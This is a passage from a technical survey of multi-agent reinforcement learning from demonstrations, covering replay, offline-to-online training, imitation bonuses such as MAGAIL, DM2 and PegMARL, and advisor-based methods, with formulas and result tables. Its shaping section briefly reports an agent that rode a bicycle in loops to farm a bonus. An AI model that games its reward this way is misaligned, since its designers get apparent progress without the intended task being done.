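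A person played each of 42 games between three and twelve times. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher on 41 of the games than the same kind of learner without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best demonstration in 14 games.

Hester and colleagues tested replay alone on two games. One method filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start, and another mixed them into every batch throughout training. Both did far worse than DQfD, and worse than a method that used a different imitation loss.

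### When the recorded teammates are gone

An Atari game responds to a given action the same way whether a person or a network is playing. In a team, the outcome of an action also depends on what the agent's teammates do, and the teammates in the recordings are not the ones the agent is now learning with.

Suppose two robots earn 10 when they push a box together, and a robot that pushes alone loses 1. In the recordings the partner always pushes, so the agent learns from replay that pushing is worth 10. A partner that is still learning might push only one time in ten, which would make pushing worth 0.1. DQfD never deletes its demonstrations, so replaying them keeps moving the estimate back towards 10. The ten-step term makes this worse because it adds up ten steps of rewards that the recorded partner helped to earn. Recorded opponents cause the same problem if the current opponents no longer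 make the recorded mistakes.

A central critic, which takes every agent's action as input, can assign different values to pushing together and pushing alone. But it has no data on joint actions the demonstrators never took. For three robots with six actions each, a demonstration typically shows only one of the 216 possible joint actions in a given state.

Policies cloned separately for each agent can also fail to coordinate. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and the left one goes first in half of the demonstrations and the right one in the other half. If each robot clones only its own part, each independently goes first with probability one half, so in half of their meetings both go or both wait, which never happens in the demonstrations. *Team learning from human demonstration with coordination confidence* (Banerjee, Vittanala and Taylor, 2019) gives a two-agent example in which clones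 trained separately on each agent's part of a joint demonstration always coordinate in one joint state but fail more than 83% of the time in another.

To fix this, Banerjee and colleagues give each agent the whole joint demonstration. The agent compares the distribution of joint actions that independent clones would produce with the distribution in the recordings. Its confidence score is $1 - d/\sqrt{2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two distributions. At the doorway, independent clones give each of the four joint actions a probability of 1/4, while the recordings give two of them a probability of 1/2 each, so the distance is 0.5 and the confidence is about 0.65. Where confidence is low, the agent relies more on what it has learned from reward. This sped up learning in the three two-agent tasks they tried.

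*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies DQfD to a team more directly, training five allied drones on human demonstrations and the drones' pooled experience. However, DQfD did poorly in Subramanian and colleagues' Pommerman experiment.

### Phasing out the demonstrations

If recordings become less relevant as the agents learn, one answer is to use fewer of them over time. Lee and Lee (2019), in *Improved Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Augmented by Mixing Demonstrations*, did this with demonstrations from a centralised policy, which sees more than any single agent can. Each training step uses a batch of 32 episodes. At step $k$, each episode in the batch is a stored demonstration with probability

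$$\rho_k = \eta^k$$

and otherwise a new episode played by the current policies. With $\eta = 0.999$, half of the batch still consists of demonstrations after about 690 steps, and less than 1% after 4,600.

Lee and Lee use the demonstrations to train the policy but not the critic. The centralised policy achieves higher returns than agents with partial observations can, so training the critic on its returns would make the critic overestimate how well the agents can do. When a demonstration's return exceeds the critic's estimate for the current policies, the update makes the demonstrated actions more likely.

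In one test task, two agents get a reward of 10 for each small box that either pushes to a goal line alone and 100 for a large box they push there together. With ten steps per episode, the best possible average return is 223.74. Agents without demonstrations mostly pushed the small boxes and averaged 54.79. Agents with demonstrations averaged 226.40, which matches the optimum within sampling error. These results are for the best of five trained policies.

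The results depended on the rate of decay. At $\eta = 0.9$, demonstrations make up almost none of the batch within 50 steps, and on one task they made no visible difference. At 0.9999, they still fill over a third of the batch when training ends after 10,000 steps, and the results were worse than at 0.999.

However, no schedule can make up for a demonstrator that knows too much. In the dec-tiger problem, two agents choose between a door with a tiger behind it and a door with treasure. They can listen for the tiger first, but the sounds they hear are unreliable. Agents trained without demonstrations always listened and never opened a door, for a return of −20 over ten steps. Lee and Lee then tried a demonstrator that knew where the tiger was. It never needed to listen, and agents trained on its episodes got a return of −145.18. Training on episodes from a second demonstrator, which knew only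 what the two agents had heard between them, raised the return to 10.62, out of a possible 15.18. The second kind of demonstrator can be harder to get, since the software that solved this version of dec-tiger could not solve the equivalent versions of the other two test problems.

### Recordings from a different world

Recordings of people add another mismatch, because the simulator's dynamics differ from the real world's. In *Adaptive Action Supervision in Reinforcement Learning from Real-World Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2024) pretrained agents on 1,385 sequences around a last pass, taken from tracking data for 54 matches in Japan's top football league. The agents then learned in a simple football simulator against trained defenders rather than the recorded ones.

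Fujii and colleagues replaced DQfD's margin loss with a cross-entropy loss on the action values:

$$J_{AS}(Q) = -\sum_t \log \frac{\exp Q(s_t, a^E_{t'})}{\sum_a \exp Q(s_t, a)}$$

The margin loss stops once the demonstrated action's value is 0.8 above the rest, while this loss always pushes it further above them. The time index $t'$ accounts for the difference in dynamics. If simulated players run more slowly than real ones, the action recorded at step 20 may suit step 25 of the simulation. The method therefore aligns the two trajectories in time, as LEED does, and copies the action from the matching moment.

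In a task with two attackers and two defenders, where a goal earned a reward of 10, agents trained with the new loss averaged 8.00 after 500,000 steps. Agents trained without demonstrations averaged 1.40, and DQfD scored zero. With four attackers against eight defenders, agents trained with the new loss reached 6.00, those without demonstrations reached 0.16, and DQfD again scored zero.

These football scores were identical without the time alignment. Alignment also made little difference in a simpler chase task, where the reward was 0.29 with it and 0.26 without. The test set had only five episodes, so four goals would give the score of 8.00. In the smaller task, the agents simply passed and shot, whereas the professional attackers in the recordings ran towards the goal first. This worked in the simulator, and the agents scored the same before and after the 500,000 steps of reinforcement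 learning.

### How a cloned start gets lost

Many multi-agent methods train a separate policy network, or actor, using the critic's estimates. Behaviour cloning pretrains only the actor, so the critic starts with random weights. The first updates push the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly by chance. The critic improves only as the agents gather experience, and by the time its estimates are useful, the actor may have lost much of what it learned from the demonstrations. In a team, each agent that gets worse also changes the experience from which its teammates' critics learn.

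One precaution is to train the critic on the demonstrations as well. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations for Flocking Control* (Qiu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) did this with a method called PwD-MARL. Three simulated agents had to reach a target together without hitting obstacles or one another. The demonstrator was a hand-designed controller that pulled agents towards the target and pushed them away from obstacles. It succeeded in 80.3% of its 3,000 recorded episodes.

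During pretraining, the critic minimises its temporal-difference error on the recordings plus a small penalty on its weights. The actor of agent $i$ minimises

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\left[-Q_i(o, a_1, \dots, \pi_i(o_i), \dots, a_n)\right] + \beta_i \, \mathbb{E}\left[(\pi_i(o_i) - a_i)^2\right]$$

where $o$ contains all the agents' observations. The first part favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second keeps the actor close to the recorded actions, where the critic has data. The weight $\beta_i$ grows with the size of the critic's estimates so that neither part swamps the other. After 300,000 pretraining steps, the agents discard the demonstrations and continue with MADDPG, the standard method from the Buzzwire test. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs.

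| Training method | After 100,000 episodes | After 200,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG without demonstrations | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Cloned start, then MADDPG | 83.0% | 87.2% |
| Demonstrations used throughout training | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| PwD-MARL | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| PwD-MARL without the cloning part | 88.2% | 90.1% |
| PwD-MARL without the critic's part in the actor's loss | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| PwD-MARL without the penalty on the critic's weights | 86.7% | 87.2% |

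PwD-MARL performed better after 100,000 episodes than MADDPG did after 200,000. Starting from a policy cloned from demonstrations, as the StarCraft II program AlphaStar did, was no better than training from scratch.

But an untrained critic cannot be the whole explanation. When Qiu and colleagues pretrained the critic but trained the actor only by cloning, the agents still did no better than MADDPG. Removing cloning lowered performance by only about one percentage point. Most of the benefit came from training the actor on the recordings with reinforcement learning before it started to act. However, Qiu and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, and some of these differences are small.

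PwD-MARL still outperformed the other methods when the demonstrations succeeded only 72.4% of the time, or when it had half as many episodes. The method initialized by behavior cloning and the one that used demonstrations throughout training both performed worse than MADDPG.

In *Hybrid Learning for Multi-agent Cooperation with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Peng, Xing and Cao (2020) trained the critic before the actors. They ran simple scripts through 100,000 simulated battles and trained the critic to predict the returns. They then improved the scripts' joint actions by switching each agent in turn to the action with the highest predicted return, while the other agents kept theirs. The actors learned from the improved actions, and the critic later trained on returns from the actors' own play. On average, the trained agents won 80% of battles, the scripts 19%, and the best competing method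 57%. However, the procedure needs a simulator that can try every alternative action from a given state, and 100,000 battles is a lot of experience to collect.

### From offline data to online training

Recent work usually replaces cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which trains both the policy and the critic on a fixed dataset with recorded rewards. These rewards mean the agents can learn from mediocre play without copying all of it. The agents then train online in the environment.

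Even a pretrained critic can lose what it has learned. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline-to-Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Offline Value Function Memory...*, stored situations that pretrained agents met and tracked the values the critics assigned to those situations. With several existing methods, the values dropped sharply as soon as online training began, and the agents had to relearn what they had already learned from the data.

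Their method, OVMSE, keeps a frozen copy of the offline critic, $\bar{Q}_{\text{off}}$, and trains the new one towards

$$\max\left(\bar{Q}_{\text{off}}(\tau, a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(\tau', a')\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the agents' history of observations and actions. A value can rise when the agents discover something better, but at first it cannot fall below the remembered one. That would be harmful if the remembered value were too high, as in the box-pushing example, so the weight on this target shrinks during training in favour of the ordinary one.

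OVMSE also limits exploration. If each of six agents acts at random 20% of the time, all six follow their learned policies on only 26% of steps. OVMSE divides the exploration rate by the number of agents, which raises that share to 82%. Most exploratory actions then happen while the other agents are following their learned policies.

Zhong and colleagues tested OVMSE on battles from the game StarCraft II. In the hardest battle, with six units against eight, OVMSE won 71% of the time after pretraining on one of two datasets and then training for 3 million online steps. Continuing with an ordinary learning objective after the same kind of pretraining won 51%, and learning from scratch won 32%. OVMSE reached a 40% win rate about 1.5 million steps before the other methods. In a battle of five units against six, OVMSE won 69% on one of the two datasets, slightly less than the 71% for ordinary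 continuation.

Offline data can also do harm. Offline methods often lower the estimated values of actions missing from the data, which is sensible while the agents can't test those actions. When Zhong and colleagues kept this penalty during online training, agents had win rates of only 20% to 24% in the five-against-six battle, compared with 64% for agents that learned from scratch.

### Choosing between old and new actions, agent by agent

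OVMSE preserves old values, while the newer *Sim2O* (Song and Yang, 2026) preserves old policies. It builds on the observation that some agents may outgrow their offline policies sooner than their teammates. If the whole team must act on either its old policies or its new ones, it has only two joint actions to choose from, whereas letting each of $N$ agents choose separately gives $2^N$, or 256 for eight agents.

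Sim2O first trains the policies and a central critic on the offline data. It then freezes one copy of the policies and goes on training another. At every online step, it builds the joint action as follows:

1. Each agent gets one proposed action from its frozen policy and one from its current policy. The list of candidates starts with the joint action in which everyone uses the current policy.
2. The algorithm goes through the agents in random order. For each agent, it copies every candidate on the list and swaps in that agent's frozen proposal.
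3. The critic scores all candidates, and the algorithm keeps up to five. It draws them at random with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)/\tau)$, where $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the critic's estimate for the team and the temperature $\tau$ is 5, so better candidates are more likely to survive.
4. After the last agent, it draws one of the remaining candidates by the same rule, and the team carries it out.

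The resulting transitions go into a buffer, and by default training batches mix offline and online data in equal parts. With eight agents, choosing actions took 13 times as long as in plain fine-tuning, but a complete training step took 5% longer. The search requires the central critic, so agents that must later act on their own observations can't use it and rely on their current policies alone.

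Song and Yang tested Sim2O on simulated walking and running bodies, with different agents controlling different joints. They used 14 combinations of body, division into agents and dataset, with five training runs of a million online steps for each. They compared Sim2O with multi-agent versions of four single-agent methods, all pretrained in the same way. Sim2O had the highest average return in all 14 cases. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 2% to 19%, with a median of about 5%, and some of the smaller leads are within the variation between runs.

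Sim2O's lead over plain fine-tuning was much larger. On a running body controlled jointly by six agents, with data saved while training a team partway, fine-tuning ended at 710 and Sim2O at 3,146. The four other methods scored between 2,328 and 2,851 on the same data, so most of that gap comes from handling the transition with some care, and much less from choosing agent by agent.

A further test suggests that the critic remains a weak point. Song and Yang had it score all 64 combinations of the six agents' actions and always took the one it rated highest. After 300,000 steps this gave 3,521, while the partial random search gave 3,844. They attribute the difference to the exhaustive search being more likely to find actions that the critic overrates. But always taking the top-rated combination also removes exploration, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

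With four agents controlling a four-legged body, longer pretraining raised the return after 300,000 online steps from 1,060 with a single pretraining update to 1,913 with 1,000 updates and 2,038 with 10,000. These updates required computing time but no environment steps. Song and Yang compare only methods that start from offline data, so their results don't show how many steps the data saved over learning from scratch.

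The results also vary more than the main comparison suggests. For the six-agent running body, the return in one test was 3,135 after 300,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 42 across three runs. In another test, which used the same dataset and the default mix of old and new data, the return was 1,662 after 500,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 884.

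## Rewarding agents for behaving like the demonstrator

Demonstrations can provide rewards as well as training data for replay and pretraining. At every step, each agent receives a bonus that depends on how closely its behaviour resembles the demonstrator's, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises this bonus together with the task's reward. In sparse-reward tasks like Buzzwire, the bonus gives agents something to learn from before their first success.

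### A classifier as a source of reward

Researchers usually define similar behaviour through the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

This is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Behaviour cloning compares only the first factor, the choice of action, and only in recorded states. To match the whole occupancy measure, the learner must also visit each state about as often as the demonstrator does, so it gains by returning to the demonstrator's states after drifting away from them.

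Nobody can compute occupancy measures exactly for a large task, but a classifier can compare samples from them. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon built generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on this idea in 2016. The classifier, called the discriminator, outputs a number $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. It learns to give high numbers to the demonstrator's behaviour and low numbers to the learner's by maximising

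$$\sum_{s,a} \Big( \rho_E(s,a) \, \log D(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a) \, \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) \Big)$$

where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and $\rho_\pi$ is the learner's. In practice, averages over samples replace the sum. The learner receives the reward $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, which makes this reward equal to $\log(1 + \rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. If the demonstrator takes an action three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. Once the learner takes it equally often, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward has dropped to 0.69. The discriminator therefore has to keep training alongside the policy. When the two occupancy measures match everywhere, all actions earn the same and the learner has no reason to change.

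*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended GAIL to several agents. The form of the discriminator in this method, MAGAIL, depends on the type of game. Cooperative agents share one reward, agents in mixed games each have their own discriminator, and the two players of a zero-sum game receive opposite rewards.

In one cooperative test, a "speaker" knows which of three landmarks is the goal and has to guide a "listener" that doesn't. With 200 recorded episodes, the cooperative version of MAGAIL performed as well as the demonstrators, while behaviour cloning was still far behind with 400. MAGAIL also did better when conditions differed from those in the demonstrations. In another test, walking robots had to carry a plank over bumpy ground after learning from ten demonstrations recorded on flat ground with heavier weights. The robots trained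 by behaviour cloning failed 40% of the time, compared with 26% for those trained with MAGAIL.

MAGAIL is pure imitation because it does not use the task's reward. Later methods add the task reward to the discriminator's reward. This approach is still used for single robots. For example, *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains a robot to walk using a weighted sum of the two rewards.

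### DM2: one target for each agent

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2023), in *DM2*, applied the combined reward to teams that train without a central critic or communication. Each agent $i$ has its own policy, critic and discriminator, and learns from

$$r_i = r_{\text{env}} + c \, r_{i,\text{GAIL}}$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the team's reward and $c$ sets the weight of the imitation bonus. The discriminator compares agent $i$ only with the demonstrator that played its role. In the experiments it looked at observations and not at actions, so the recordings didn't have to include actions.

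It isn't obvious that agents who each match their own demonstrator will also match the demonstrators as a team. Suppose agent $i$ picks its demonstrator's action with probability $p_i$. Then

$$P(\text{all agents match}) \ge 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

If three agents each match the demonstrators 95% of the time, all three match at least 85% of the time. Raising one agent's match rate $p_i$ raises this bound, unless the agent's new behaviour leads its teammates into states where they match less often. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every state keeps some minimum probability of being visited. They also assume that agents update in turns and that each update brings the agent closer to its target. They prove that, under these assumptions, the team converges to the demonstrators' joint policy. Their practical algorithm departs from this setting because all agents update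 after the same batch of experience and each sees only part of the battlefield.

DM2 was tested on three StarCraft II battles, with 1,000 recorded episodes for each. It learned significantly faster than independent PPO, the same learner without the bonus. When the recordings came from partly trained PPO teams, DM2 also ended with a higher win rate than the demonstrators. QMIX and RMAPPO, which use central information during training, learned faster than DM2. In two of the battles, all methods finished at similar win rates, so the demonstrations only sped up learning.

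The agents' success depended heavily on the task's reward. In further tests in the 2022 version of *DM2*, agents that received only the imitation bonus won far fewer battles than agents that received only the task's reward. Better demonstrations improved the results, but the gains soon levelled off. When the agents copied their own best past episodes instead, the results were inconsistent, possibly because a team that rarely succeeds has few good episodes to copy.

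### Why the recordings have to fit together

In *Beyond Joint Demonstrations*, Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025) describe two agents that must swap places and have two paths to choose from. If the demonstrators trained together, one learned to take the upper path and the other the lower, so each agent can follow its own recordings without meeting the other. But if each demonstrator practised alone, both may have used the upper path, so the bonus would reward the agents for colliding. Recordings that use each path half the time don't solve the problem, because the agents can still choose the same path, just as separately cloned robots clash at a doorway.

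Wang, Durugkar and colleagues call recordings compatible if some joint policy can give every agent its recorded occupancy measure at once. Recordings of demonstrators that trained together are compatible because the demonstrators' own joint policy does this. The paper's example of incompatible recordings is set in a world of four tiles, each with room for only one agent. Both agents' recordings show them standing on tile A, so the agents can't both match their recordings, however long they train.

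To test which properties of the recordings matter, they made four sets for a battle of five units against six. The demonstrators had either trained as one team or come from separately trained teams of similar quality, and the recordings for different agents came from either the same episodes or different ones. Whether the demonstrators had trained together made more difference than whether the recordings shared episodes, which had little effect.

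One likely reason is that a trained team settles on one way to coordinate, so one agent's recording from one episode fits a teammate's from another. People may be less consistent. Even two operators who practised together may sometimes swap sides between episodes, and separate targets for each agent then lose the information about who goes where.

### PegMARL: checking whether the copied action worked

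Single-agent demonstrations are easier to collect than joint ones, but they may not be compatible. Yu and colleagues designed PegMARL (personalised expert-guided MARL) to use them anyway, starting from the idea that a conflict often changes the result of an action. For example, an agent that moves right in a solo demonstration always reaches the next cell, but in a team the same move fails if a teammate is standing there.

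PegMARL therefore trains two discriminators for each agent. The behaviour discriminator $D_1(s,a)$ judges whether an action looks like the demonstrator's. The transition discriminator $D_2(s,a,s')$ also sees the agent's next state $s'$, so it can judge whether the action had the effect it had in the demonstration. Training repeats these steps:

1. The team plays with its current policies and stores what happened.
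2. For each agent, the algorithm draws equally many transitions $(s, a, s')$ from the solo recordings and from the team's play. Here $s$ is the agent's own local state, such as its position.
3. Both discriminators train to tell the two sources apart.
4. The algorithm replaces the agent's reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = r - \eta \, D_2(s,a,s') \, \log(1 - D_1(s,a))$$

5. The agent updates its policy with this new reward, using an ordinary policy-gradient method. Yu and colleagues used MAPPO, a version of PPO in which the critic sees the whole team's state.

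Because the logarithm is negative, the second term adds to the reward. Take $\eta = 0.05$, the value in the gridworld experiments, and suppose $D_1$ is 0.8 for moving right. If the next cell is free, the move has its usual effect and $D_2$ might be 0.9. If a teammate blocks the way, the agent stays where it is and $D_2$ might be 0.1. The bonuses are

$$\text{free: } -0.05 \times 0.9 \times \log 0.2 \approx 0.072 \qquad \text{blocked: } -0.05 \times 0.1 \times \log 0.2 \approx 0.008$$

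Without $D_2$, the agent would earn 0.080 in both cases. In the swapping example, an agent that meets its teammate on the upper path loses most of its bonus there. It can still earn the full bonus on the lower path if its recordings include that path. Otherwise, it can learn to go that way only from the task's reward.

The check ignores teammates, because $D_2$ takes only the agent's own state as input. If an agent reaches its goal and then stands in a teammate's way, its behavior still matches its recordings exactly, so its bonus doesn't fall.

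### Lava, doors and StarCraft

Yu and colleagues first tested PegMARL in two gridworlds, using demonstrations from single agents that each took about two hours to train. In the lava world, up to four agents must walk around a pond of lava to the diagonally opposite positions. The team earns between 9 and 10 when everyone arrives, depending on the time taken, and agents lose 1 when they collide. If anyone steps into the lava, the episode ends.

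MAPPO without demonstrations failed to learn anything useful. MAGAIL did worse, because the agents copied the solo routes and kept colliding. DM2, adapted to solo recordings, did learn, but more slowly as the team grew. PegMARL reached higher rewards and was less affected by increases in team size. It also did well with poor recordings, whose average reward was about half that of the good ones.

In these tests, DM2 was essentially PegMARL without the transition discriminator $D_2$, so the gap between them suggests that $D_2$ helps. However, the weight on the bonus also differed (0.02 for DM2 and 0.05 for PegMARL), which may account for some of the gap.

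In the door world, a green agent must stand on a square to hold a door open for a red agent. Most methods learned the easy version, and PegMARL learned it fastest. MAGAIL failed because the green agent's recordings show it walking to the square but not waiting there. In the hard version, the green agent must also step aside once the red agent is through, so that the red agent can reach a further room. Only PegMARL and DM2 learned this version well, and PegMARL was again faster. Both had to use the task's reward to learn to step aside, because no solo recording shows this move.

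The StarCraft tests used joint demonstrations from teams that won about 30% of their battles. When the demonstrators had trained together, PegMARL did as well as DM2 or better. Yu and colleagues then used demonstrators from separately trained teams. DM2's win rate fell sharply in both battles, and almost to zero in the five-against-six battle. PegMARL learned slightly more slowly than before but reached a similar win rate.

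In the original DM2 experiments, agents without demonstrations eventually matched DM2 in that same battle, so incompatible demonstrations seem to be worse than none. But Yu and colleagues kept DM2's original bonus weight of 0.3, and multiplying by $D_2$ always makes the bonus smaller. Their results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from detecting failed actions and how much from weakening a harmful bonus.

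PegMARL's results were more mixed in an outside test. *MATES* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) compared several methods on path finding with 64 agents and on two simulated robot tasks with eight agents, adapting PegMARL so that all agents shared one policy and one pair of discriminators. No baseline, including PegMARL, was consistently the best. The paper's own method did about as well overall without using recordings. It freezes the trained solo policy and trains a small network that alters the policy's observations to account for nearby agents. For anyone who already has a solo policy, this may be simpler than recording it and training discriminators on the recordings.

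PegMARL also has no proof of convergence. The convergence argument for DM2 doesn't apply to PegMARL, because demonstrations of agents acting alone don't determine a joint policy for the team to converge to. Yu and colleagues expect difficulties in tasks that need constant teamwork, such as lifting an object together.

Zhang and colleagues' beam-lifting task, Balance, is of this kind. One agent cannot lift the beam, so a useful solo demonstration is hard to imagine, and the team gets no reward until the lift succeeds. Zhang and colleagues didn't test PegMARL, but they point out that its agents can learn to cooperate only from the reward. Agents on Balance would almost never receive that reward.

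### How a bonus can change the best policy

An extra reward can also teach agents the wrong behavior. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal. Given a bonus that had seemed sensible, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

In a team, a bonus for solo behaviour can remove the incentive to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt from the start of this report, stag earns 4 with a partner and nothing alone, while hare earns 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise. A hunter recorded alone would always hunt hare, because nobody can catch a stag alone. Suppose imitation adds a bonus $b$ for hunting hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, stag pays more only when

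$$4p > 2 + p + b, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{2 + b}{3}$$

Without a bonus for hunting hare, hunting stag is the better choice only if a hunter is more than two-thirds sure that its partner will do the same. A bonus of 0.5 raises that threshold to five-sixths. If the bonus is above 1, hunting hare gives a higher reward even when the partner is certain to hunt stag, so the best outcome, in which both hunt stag, is no longer an equilibrium.

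Some bonuses are safe. Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number $\Phi_i(s)$ for agent $i$, with zero for states that end the episode, and pays the discounted change:

$$F_i(s, s') = \gamma \Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

Over an episode that starts in $s_0$, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by riding in loops. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved that this kind of bonus never changes a game's Nash equilibria, and that no other bonus based on the states before and after a step preserves them in every game.

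A weaker condition can be enough to preserve the equilibria of a particular game. According to *ARMS* (2026), a deterministic game keeps the same equilibria if the new reward ranks each agent's possible trajectories in the same order as the old one, given the other agents' policies. Imitation bonuses don't generally meet this condition either, as the hunter example shows.

PegMARL's bonus is not potential-based. Agents can earn more by making an episode last longer, because $-\log(1 - D_1)$ is never below zero, although Yu and colleagues describe the bonus as negative for behaviour that departs from the demonstrations. When both discriminators are at 0.5, as when an agent matches its demonstrations exactly, the agent earns about 0.017 per step. At that rate, 58 extra steps would offset the gridworlds' largest time penalty. Discounting discourages delay, and the agents in the experiments finished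 their tasks, but a larger $\eta$ or a smaller final reward could change that.

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators' joint policy is an equilibrium for the task's reward, it remains one after DM2 adds its bonus, whatever the weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that other equilibria survive. If both demonstrators hunt hare, which is an equilibrium, a large enough bonus for copying them preserves that outcome but eliminates the better equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't cover the partly trained demonstrators in the StarCraft tests, unless their policies happened to be an equilibrium.

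The simplest precaution is to phase the bonus out. PIES, a single-agent method from Behboudian and colleagues, similarly steers the policy towards outside advice early in training and gradually reduces this influence to zero. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning, and agents given misleading advice still reached the optimal policy. In a team, phasing out the bonus restores the original game but may not undo what the agents have learned. Two hunters who have learned to hunt hare have no reason to switch when the bonus ends, because a hunter who tries for stag alone earns nothing.

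## Asking an advisor for actions during training

Replay and imitation bonuses both depend on recorded demonstrations, which cover only the situations that came up during recording. If the demonstrator is still available during training, it can act as an advisor and recommend an action for the learner's current state. The learner follows the recommendation with some probability, called its trust in the advisor. This probability starts high and falls to zero, so the finished policy runs without the advisor.

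Live advice avoids one problem with recordings of a team, which is that the recorded partner may act differently from the current one. In the earlier box-pushing example, replay makes the robot overestimate the value of pushing because the recorded partner always pushes. If an advisor tells the robot to push during training, the robot stores the result of pushing with its current partner, which early in training is usually a loss of 1. Even if the advice is poor, this result reflects how the current partner behaves.

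Subramanian and colleagues argue that stored demonstrations are poorly suited to multi-agent learning because opponents keep changing, while an advisor can adapt its recommendations to them in real time. Some advisors adapt only partly. For example, a rule based only on the current board accounts for an opponent's position but gives the same advice whether that opponent is reckless or cautious.

### Learning with one advisor

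Their main algorithm is ADMIRAL-DM (the letters stand for Advising Multiple Intelligent Reinforcement Agents – Decision Making). Each agent $j$ keeps a value $Q_j(s, \mathbf{a})$ for every state and joint action, and training repeats these steps:

1. With probability $\epsilon'$ the agent takes the advisor's action, and with probability $\epsilon$ a random one. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value, given what it expects the others to do.
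2. Everyone acts. The agent observes all the actions and rewards and the next state $s'$.
3. The agent chooses its next action by the same rule, which completes the next joint action $\mathbf{a}'$, and updates its values:

$$Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\left[r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',\mathbf{a}')\right]$$

4. At the end of each episode, $\epsilon'$ and $\epsilon$ fall by a fixed amount.

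The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The update uses the action the agent will take next, whether the agent or the advisor chose it. Early values therefore mostly reflect the advisor's play, and they shift toward the agent's own play as its trust in the advisor falls.

The paper's pseudocode for step 1 has an error. It draws a random number, follows the advisor if the number is below $\epsilon'$, and explores only if it lies between $\epsilon'$ and $\epsilon$, so an agent would never explore while its trust $\epsilon'$ exceeds its exploration rate $\epsilon$. The upper bound for exploring should be $\epsilon' + \epsilon$.

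Because the value table covers every joint action, neural networks replace it in larger games. In the actor-critic version, ADMIRAL-DM(AC), only the critic needs the other agents' information, so the trained agents can act using only their own observations.

### Measuring the advisor first

How high should trust be at the start? A second algorithm, ADMIRAL-AE (for Advisor Evaluation), estimates how well things go if everyone follows the advisor. It changes one term of the update:

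$$Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\Big[r_j + \gamma \sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \sigma_1(a'_1 \mid s') \cdots \sigma_n(a'_n \mid s')\, Q_j(s',\mathbf{a}')\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_i(a'_i \mid s')$ is the probability that the advisor recommends action $a'_i$ to agent $i$. The sum is the value of the next state under the advisor's recommendations, whatever the agents actually do.

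Subramanian and colleagues work through a game with one state and two agents, each with two actions, where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.9 and all values start at zero. The agents play "up" and "left" and earn 2 each, so the value of that joint action becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. They play the same actions again, and this time the advisor splits its recommendation evenly between each agent's actions. Each of the four joint actions has probability 1/4, and only the one they played has a nonzero value, so the probability-weighted sum of the values is 1.8/4 = 0.45. The new value is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 0.45), or about 2.34.

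After a full run of ADMIRAL-AE, the reward it collected sets the initial trust for ADMIRAL-DM:

$$\epsilon'_0 = \frac{CR - RCR}{MCR - RCR}$$

$CR$ is the cumulative reward with the advisor, $RCR$ is the cumulative reward with an advisor that recommends random actions, and $MCR$ is the maximum cumulative reward any agent could collect. An advisor no better than chance gets a trust value of 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

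In one test, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid had to avoid pits and reach a goal at the same moment, for a reward of 2 each. The maximum total reward over 2,000 episodes is 4,000, or 3,800 after a 5% deduction for random exploration. The total was 930 with the random advisor and 3,560 with the best one. For the best advisor, the formula gives (3,560 − 930) / (3,800 − 930) = 0.92, which the researchers rounded up to 1.

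| Advisor | Cumulative reward | Ratio | Initial trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rules for every cell | 3,560 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Right only next to the goal or a pit | 1,700 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Heads for the goal but ignores pits | 1,030 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Random | 930 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should always follow the second advisor in a few cells and never in the rest, but with a single probability for all cells, it follows the advisor 30% of the time in each one.

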